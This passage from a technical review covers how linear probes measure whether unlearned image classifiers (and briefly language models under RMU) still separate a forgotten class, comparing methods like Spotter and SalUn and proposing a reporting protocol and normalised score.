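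The guarantee is exact for the data or distribution that has zero covariance, but only approximate for new images. It concerns average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that linear scores may still rank examples of the two groups better than chance. Accuracy can also exceed chance. For example, suppose a feature equals −1 for three quarters of one group and 3 for the rest, and the other group has the same values with opposite signs. Both means are zero, so cross-entropy training learns nothing from the feature, but a threshold at zero classifies 75% of the examples correctly. The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers or features read before the erasure.

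For class unlearning, the most important condition is that the concept has two values. If the concept is "airplane or not", the guarantee covers the binary probe of *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* but not a probe that chooses among all ten classes. In the three-class example, the projection puts class one exactly halfway between the others, so no single linear boundary can separate it from both, but the all-class head identifies it perfectly. In a fully collapsed network with balanced classes, the covariance of the features is the same in every direction the classes span. LEACE then reduces to removing the direction of the airplane mean, which is what POUR-P does.

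Extending the guarantee to the all-class probe would require the features to have zero covariance with every class label. All ten class means would then be equal, so the retained classes would be linearly guarded too. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the features and a second label, but it could not do so for all nine retained classes. The ten class indicators add up to one, so their covariances with the features add up to zero, and setting one covariance to zero must change at least one of the others.

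### Contracting the forgotten images to a point

In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) train the network to shrink the features of forgotten images to zero while preserving those of retained images. The network then gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes on the forgotten images. The researchers argue that no change to the head can recover what this contraction removes.

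That holds when the forget set mixes images of many classes, since no head can tell apart images with identical features, but not when the forget set is one whole class. Perfect contraction would put every airplane image at the centre, as POUR-P does in the collapsed case, and a probe trained on labelled images could recognise them all. If m forgotten classes shared that point, the probe's average accuracy across them could be at most 1/m. The contraction may be incomplete on new images, which could help or hurt the probe.

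Jung and colleagues also propose a recovery test that fits a linear map from the unlearned network's features back to the original network's, using images outside the forget set. Across 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the map restored forget accuracy to within 5% to 15% of the original model's according to the paper's introduction, or "within a few percent" according to its abstract. Their own method withstands the test, as expected, because the map sends all the contracted features to the same place. The test helps find features that unlearning has only distorted, but it needs the original network and doesn't replace a labelled probe.

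### Scattering the forgotten class

Spotter, the defence that Ha and colleagues propose against their own prototype attack, pushes the forgotten images apart. It combines three losses:

L = λ₁Lᵤ + (1 − λ₁)Lₒ + λ₂L_sim

Lᵤ trains the network to reproduce the original model's probabilities on forgotten images, with the forgotten class masked out. Lₒ does the same on slightly perturbed copies of those images, to protect the retained classes near the boundary. L_sim is the average cosine between the features of two forgotten images from the same class. If ū is the average of the n feature vectors after scaling each to length one, then

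L_sim = ( n‖ū‖² − 1 ) / ( n − 1 )

for one forgotten class. Lowering this loss is therefore the same as shrinking the average direction of the class, which is what the prototype attack tries to estimate. The table shows how accuracy depends on the weight λ₂. The attack's settings are the same as before, but retain accuracy here is on test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class: after attack | CIFAR-10: retained classes | CIFAR-100, 10 classes: after attack | CIFAR-100: retained classes |
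|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotter, λ₂ = 0 | 99.7 | 94.2 | – | – |
| Spotter, λ₂ = 0.1 | 62.1 | 94.0 | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| Spotter, λ₂ = 1 | 0.2 | 94.0 | 3.0 | 75.9 |
| Retrained reference | 58.7 | 94.7 | 44.6 | 76.3 |

Output forget accuracy on test images is 0.2% or less in every Spotter run. Without the dispersion loss, the attack recovers almost the entire class, so this loss provides nearly all the protection. Adding Spotter to other methods gives similar protection on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success falls from 95% to 0.3% for SalUn and from 84% to almost zero for DELETE. The protection is weaker for UNSC on ten CIFAR-100 classes, where the attack's success falls from 74% to 19%.

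The attack in these results replaces only the forgotten class's row, using an average that Spotter was designed to make useless. A full probe might do much better. In the projected three-class example, suppose that half the forgotten images had features (1, 0) and the other half (−1, 0). Their average direction would be zero and L_sim would be at its minimum, yet the all-class head from the example would still classify all of them correctly. ResNet features cannot be negative, so this exact arrangement is impossible, but forgotten images could still scatter across entries that the retained classes don't use. Lᵤ may counteract this by giving forgotten images some of the retained classes' scores. Ha and colleagues also note that SalUn with Spotter leaves a small cluster of forgotten images in a two-dimensional plot, and that an attacker could use this cluster to partly rebuild the class.

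Spotter also works on CLIP, where the text vectors act as the head. Ha and colleagues kept those vectors fixed and updated only the image encoder to forget ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy on these classes fell from 54.2% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 55.8% to 55.0%. Because the text vectors stayed the same, the image features must have changed, though they may still be separable.

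### Adversaries, compression and earlier layers

One can train the network against a classifier that detects forgotten features, instead of specifying where those features should go. RLACE, an older erasure method, uses a similar adversarial setup on features the network has already learned. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as optimizing a linear predictor to recover the concept and a linear transformation of limited rank to prevent that recovery.

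Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues presented a related unlearning method at ICLR 2025. According to Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, the method treats the forget set and a held-out validation set as two domains and uses gradient reversal to erase the forget set's representations. In gradient reversal, a small classifier learns to use the features to tell the domains apart. The backbone receives the classifier's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns features that make the domains look alike.

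The effect on a probe depends on the validation set. If it contained only new airplane images, the backbone would learn to represent the deleted airplanes like unseen ones. This could hide which images were in the training set but leave the class as separable as before. If the validation images came from the retained classes, matching the two domains would spread the airplanes among those classes, which defeats an all-class probe.

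The methods above mostly target the final features, but an attacker can fit a probe to an earlier layer. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) therefore attaches auxiliary modules to intermediate layers. At each of these layers, training combines a contrastive loss, which moves the features of chosen images together or apart, with a cross-entropy loss to protect the retained classes. The method can also be added to other unlearning methods.

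*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats forgetting as information compression. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) tests a method abbreviated ReprUnl, probably the same one, on a small vision transformer with CIFAR-100. Of the methods tested, ReprUnl comes closest to retraining on the three standard accuracy measures, but its features on the forget set differ most from those of a retrained network. It also has one of the largest accuracy gaps after partial relearning. Designing a method around representations evidently doesn't ensure that they match those produced by retraining.

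The same paper also trains a fresh head on frozen features, but only with the retain set. Every method then has almost zero accuracy on the forget set, even one called IU, which had kept almost all of the forgotten behaviour with its own head. This is expected because the fresh head's training data contains no examples with the forgotten labels.

### When the probe falls below the reference

*FG-OrIU* (2026) studies incremental unlearning, where deletion requests arrive one after another. It trains a new head on the full dataset and finds that earlier methods allow recovery of 15% to 70% of the original performance, while its own method makes recovery "infeasible". If so, the method removes much more than retraining from scratch without the deleted data would. Jung and colleagues explicitly aim for this, putting complete forgetting ahead of imitating a retrained network.

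If the purpose is to remove an ability, a probe forget accuracy below the reference's is a success. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR with a class-mean head comes closest to removing the ability. Its probe forget accuracy is 46 points below the reference's, and its retain accuracy is about 3 points lower.

When a class is deleted to meet a privacy request, the same gap can be a new trace of that class. The standard deviation across classes is about 6 points for UNSIR with the class-mean head and 5 for the reference, so a gap of 46 points would stand out for almost any single class. An observer might not need a retrained network for comparison, because they could run the probe on several kinds of object that the network was never meant to recognise and notice that it separates all of them well except airplanes. Contraction to a point would be even easier to detect, because the features of one kind of image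 would be unusually close to zero.

In a face recogniser, where each class is a person, an observer could test photographs of different people and look for someone whose features the network handles abnormally. This would suggest that the person had been in the training data and had asked to be deleted, facts the request may have been meant to hide. A network retrained without that person would handle their photographs like those of anyone else who wasn't in the training data.

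For such requests, it would be safer to weaken the features only as much as retraining does. Spotter can be tuned to do this on CIFAR-10, where λ₂ = 0.1 brings the prototype attack's accuracy to 62%, close to the retrained reference's 59%. But on ten CIFAR-100 classes, the same setting gives 88%, compared with 45% for the reference. Choosing the right weight therefore seems to require a retrained network for comparison, and unlearning is supposed to avoid retraining.

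## Interpreting and reporting a probe result

A probe's accuracy depends on the network's features and on the probe's design, training and labels. Language model researchers have long debated how to separate these influences. Most of their advice also applies to unlearned image classifiers, although the best-known control needs some adapting.

### What a high accuracy shows

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews what researchers have inferred from successful probes. Some take high accuracy as a sign that the features are good, others as a sign that the information is readable or easy to extract, and they often leave these terms undefined. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about quality are hard to support, but that good controls let researchers compare how easily a probe can extract a property from different features.

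For a forgotten class, high accuracy on new images is direct evidence only that a linear boundary, fitted with a given number of labels, separates most images of the class from the rest. It does not show where that separation came from.

A probe's accuracy may come largely from what the probe itself learned rather than from the model's features. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a control task with random answers. The main task was to label each word in English text with its part of speech, using features from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is accuracy on the main task minus accuracy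 on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the probe with the large hidden layer memorises far more, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe may come from extra capacity. The linear probe still gets 71% of the random labels right, so even a linear probe can learn a lot by itself.

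This control does not transfer directly to photographs. The same word appears many times in a text, so a probe that memorised a word's random label in training can reuse it in testing. Each photograph appears only once, so if every photograph had a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new ones better than chance. Testing on held-out images therefore already controls for memorisation. Belinkov sees a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences.

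Random labels are still useful for judging accuracy on the probe's own training images. With 512 features and an offset, a linear boundary can fit any division of up to 513 images into two groups, unless their feature vectors are arranged in a special way. At 1,026 images, it can fit half of all possible divisions. A probe trained on five images from each of ten classes can therefore fit almost any labels, so its training accuracy is not useful evidence.

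A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which feature vectors from a language model's chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a vector's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position, and all 50 real probes in its main analysis beat these controls. For airplanes, the obvious shortcut is blue sky. One could check for it by measuring how often the probe confuses airplanes with birds in flight and how often it recognises airplanes parked on the ground.

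*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that looked highly selective in other tests still reached 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The features can contribute too, because a probe has to identify a word before it can look up the word's label. Hewitt and Liang found evidence of this when they compared two layers of ELMo. The second layer was slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, perhaps because word identity is harder to read there.

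Selectivity also can't show whether training on the forgotten class contributed to the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the features encode the property, but that can also be true of a network never trained on the class. Belinkov describes a closer parallel to unlearning, in which researchers trained language models on data where a property had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to predict the property, even though it could not help with the task. In unlearning, the equivalent model is a network retrained without the class.

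High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Belinkov discusses a study that removed properties from a language model's features and found that even those with high probe accuracy didn't always matter to the model's performance. An unlearned classifier with zero output accuracy on the forgotten class is an extreme case, since its own head doesn't use a separation that a new head can easily learn.

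### What a low accuracy leaves open

A linear probe can fail because only a curved boundary separates the forgotten class from the retained ones. Suppose a retained class has features at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the forgotten class has features at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A straight line can put at most three of these four points on the correct side. But the product of the two features is 1 for the retained class and −1 for the forgotten one, so a probe that could multiply features would make no errors.

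However, nonlinear probes are harder to interpret. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. The network also reached 93.0% on the control task, so its advantage could come from its capacity. After the researchers adjusted the probes to be more selective, the best nonlinear one was still 1.8 points ahead, and they concluded that some of the grammatical information was not available to a bilinear probe. For unlearning, a nonlinear probe is worth trying when a linear one fails, as long as the same probe is used on the retrained networks.

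A probe may also fail because it has not finished learning, and unlearning can cause this by shrinking the features. Take a single feature with mean zero and variance σ², and fit its weight by gradient descent on half the squared error. Each step of size η multiplies the distance from the best weight by

1 − ησ²

If unlearning makes the feature ten times smaller, σ² falls by a factor of 100 and the probe needs about 100 times as many steps. The feature separates the classes as well as it did before. Weight decay of strength λ causes a similar problem, because the fitted prediction is then only a fraction of the best one:

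σ² / (σ² + λ)

With λ = 0.01, this fraction is 99% when σ² = 1 but 50% when σ² = 0.01. In a probe with many features, those with low variance lose influence. The formulas are more complicated for cross-entropy, but low-variance features still slow the probe's training. Rescaling every feature to the same variance before training would remove much of the problem.

A probe on the final features also does not test the earlier layers. Class information may remain there, as Jeon and colleagues found, and an attacker who has the weights can discard any later layers that hide it.

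Further training can also restore an ability that a probe on the frozen network does not detect, because training changes the features. This can happen in language models, for example.

### Unlearned language models

The last layer of a language model has a row for each token (a word or part of a word), not for each topic. It uses these rows to score every possible next token, and knowledge of a topic affects the scores of many tokens in many contexts. Researchers therefore probe hidden states, the feature vectors at a chosen layer and position in the text. They might train a classifier on these vectors to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

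RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method from 2024, is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from language models. It pushes the hidden states for text on the unwanted subject towards a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their original values. In the original study, linear probes on the unlearned model did only slightly better than guessing, but the researchers acknowledged that the method was vulnerable to attackers with full access to the model. Further training of the unlearned model restored much of the knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found the same for language models unlearned with several other methods.

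These results are compatible. If RMU gives many different questions nearly the same hidden states, a probe reading those states cannot tell the answers apart. The weights in other layers may still hold most of what the model knew, and a modest change to the weights could make that knowledge usable again. The failed probe is therefore only weak evidence about the whole model, even though it is good evidence about the hidden states it read.

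For language models, researchers also usually lack the most useful control, a model retrained without the forgotten subject, because making one would mean repeating the pretraining. They generally have to compare a probe with guessing or with the original model, which makes moderate accuracy hard to interpret. If a probe got 40% of four-option questions right, the extra 15 points over guessing could come from the forgotten texts or from what any language model learns from related ones.

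### A reporting protocol

The following information would let readers judge a probe result and compare it with others. Only the retrained networks take much compute to produce.

1. Accuracy on held-out images. Networks arrange their training images more tightly than new ones, so testing on training images favours networks that trained on the class. Ideally, the images used to train the probe would also be new to every network. Otherwise the original and unlearned networks have already trained on the probe's airplane images, while the retrained network has not.
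2. The probe's optimiser, length of training and regularisation, and any rescaling of the features. Differences in probe training are the likeliest reason why retrained networks score 77% in one study and 45% in another. Training every probe until its validation loss stops falling is fairer than giving each the same number of passes, because networks with smaller features need more.
3. The number of labelled images, preferably as a curve. With 5,000 images of a class, the probe may learn most of it from the labels. With five, it depends much more on how the network already arranges the features.
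4. The type of probe, its chance level and its false alarms. An all-class probe and a binary one have different chance levels, and accuracy on the forgotten class alone hides false alarms. If a probe recognises 800 of 1,000 airplanes but also calls 270 of 9,000 other images airplanes, a quarter of its airplane predictions are wrong.
5. The layer, and the exact point at which the probe reads it. With POUR-P, for example, the result depends on whether the probe comes before or after the projection.
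6. The same probe on the original network, several retrained networks and an untrained one. The original network's score is what an unchanged backbone would give. The retrained networks account for features learned from other classes, and the untrained one for what the architecture and the labels achieve without training.
7. Retain accuracy, with both the network's own head and the probe. Low accuracy on the forgotten class means little if the backbone can no longer separate the other classes either.
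8. Results for each class, with intervals. An average can hide one class that is still easy to recover, which matters if that class is the subject of a deletion request.

The untrained network is easy to overlook as a control because people expect it to do badly. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on untrained layers placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. It reached 97.2% on one of ELMo's trained layers and 96.6% on the other. Without the untrained control, either result would look like strong evidence of what the trained layers had learned.

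Plotting probe accuracy against the number of labeled examples can reveal differences that disappear when labels are plentiful. Hewitt and Liang describe an earlier study in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones on parts of speech, but fell clearly behind when the probe had fewer examples. They also cut their own training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and 400. This made the probes for parts of speech more selective but substantially reduced accuracy on grammatical dependencies, so a small training set alone isn't enough.

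For a CIFAR-10 class, the curve could show recovery with 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 images. An unlearned network might allow much better recovery than a retrained one with 50 images, but no better with 5,000. An experiment with only the full training set would miss this difference, which would benefit an attacker with 50 photographs.

Belinkov also discusses description length, which condenses such a curve into the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. One version adds up the probe's loss on each new batch of labels, measured before the probe trains on that batch. The description length is shorter when the probe learns quickly and reaches high final accuracy.

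### How large the intervals are

If a probe's true accuracy is p and the test uses n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the standard error for a single class at 80% accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and 5.7 points for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50.

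When two networks classify the same images, counting the images that only one gets right allows a more precise comparison. Suppose the probe gets 80 of 100 images right on one network and 75 on the other. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points. But if seven images are classified correctly only with the first network and two only with the second, the standard error is 3.0 points. Publishing the prediction for each image would let others make this calculation.

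Testing more classes can narrow the confidence interval on average probe accuracy far more than testing more images of the same classes. For example, Gao and colleagues tested SalUn on five single CIFAR-100 classes, and its probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points across them. Sampling 100 images per class would produce only about 4 points of spread at that accuracy, so most of the variation must come from differences between the classes or between the training runs.

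Results also vary between retraining runs. Habbati and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across random seeds for prototype recovery on CIFAR-10. Suppose the retrained networks' probe accuracies on one class are normally distributed, with a sample standard deviation of 3.5 points. With three retrained networks, the 95% prediction interval for another retrained network extends about 17 points either side of their mean. With ten, it extends about 8 points. Three retrained networks are therefore too few to show that a single unlearned network is unusual, unless the gap is very large.

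Averaging over classes reduces this noise. In Habbati and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the ten-class averages had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.1 to 1.2 points. But these averages measure how well the method works overall, and an operator who has deleted one person's class needs the result for that class.

### A normalised score

To put excess recovery on a common scale, one can divide it by the gap between the original and retrained networks:

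score = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

The score is 0 if the class is as separable as after retraining, and 1 if it is as separable as before unlearning. For SalUn on one CIFAR-10 class, it is

(92.57 − 77.35) / (94.02 − 77.35) = 15.22 / 16.67 = 0.91

so the probe recovers about 91% of the gap. The table applies the same formula to SalUn in other settings. The standard errors come from the spread between choices of forgotten class and treat the two networks' averages as independent.

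| Forgotten | Original | Retrained | SalUn | Original minus retrained | Standard error of that gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.57 | 16.67 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 75.00 | 85.20 | 77.80 | −10.20 | 5.8 | 0.73 (meaningless) |
| One Tiny-ImageNet class | 60.80 | 46.40 | 55.60 | 14.40 | 8.6 | 0.64 |
| Twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes | 66.08 | 30.36 | 56.52 | 35.72 | 1.9 | 0.73 |

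SalUn scores 0.73 in two settings, but the score is meaningful in only one of them. When SalUn forgets twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes, the probe recovers 26 of the 36 points that separate the original network from the retrained one. On the single CIFAR-100 class, SalUn is 7.4 points below the retrained network and the original is 10.2 points below it. The numerator and denominator are both negative, so their ratio is positive and looks like partial recovery.

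The negative denominator also reverses the ranking of methods. NegGrad+ has a probe accuracy of 67.20% on the same CIFAR-100 class, well below SalUn's, but its score is 1.76. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that NegGrad+ left the class much easier to recover than SalUn did.

The score is also unreliable when its denominator is positive but uncertain. For the single Tiny-ImageNet class, the gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the true gap could be close to zero and the score could take almost any value. A sensible rule would be to report the score only if the gap is several times its standard error, and always to include the three accuracies with it.

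Even the CIFAR-10 score is not precise to two decimals. Treating the three averages as independent gives a standard error of about 0.09, which is probably too high because a class that is easy for one network tends to be easy for the others. The score also depends on the scale used for accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a percentage point gained near the top represents a larger improvement than one gained lower down. Converting the accuracies to log-odds, which account for this, lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.85.

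Normalising is useful mainly because it makes studies easier to compare. SCRUB's raw probe accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class differs by almost 30 points between Gao and colleagues' experiments and *Erased, but Not Gone*, but its normalised scores are −0.15 and 0.02. Normalising cannot fully correct for a briefly trained probe, though, because longer training may raise one network's accuracy more than another's. The normalised score also does not measure damage to the retained classes, which the Relearning Score includes at least partly.

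### Wording the conclusion

For SalUn on one CIFAR-10 class, the evidence would justify a statement like this: "A linear probe trained on the full labelled training set recognised 92.6% of test images from the forgotten class, averaged over ten choices of class. The figure was 94.0% for the original network and 77.4% for networks retrained without the class. After SalUn, the class was almost as linearly separable as before unlearning, and more separable than after retraining." The probe's training settings should accompany these figures.

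SalUn's 91% is a share of an accuracy gap, not an amount of information, so it would be wrong to report that SalUn "keeps 91% of the information" about the class.

On the single CIFAR-100 class, SalUn's probe accuracy is 7.4 points below that of the retrained networks (standard error about 7.7) and 2.8 points above that of the original network (standard error about 8.9). The statement should therefore be much weaker: "Probe accuracy was 77.8% after SalUn, 75.0% before unlearning and 85.2% after retraining, averaged over five classes. These differences are too uncertain to show whether SalUn made the class harder to separate, or whether it left the class more separable than retraining would."

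The result for SCRUB on one CIFAR-10 class needs different wording because the 95% interval for its excess recovery, about −8 to +3 points, includes zero. One could write that "the probe found no clear difference between SCRUB and retraining". Calling the two equivalent within 5 points, the margin Habbati and colleagues used, would require a narrower interval.

If the probe fails on a language model, the report could suitably say, "Linear probes on the hidden states of the tested layers answered these questions only slightly better than guessing." Claiming that the model would also resist further training requires an experiment that trains it further.
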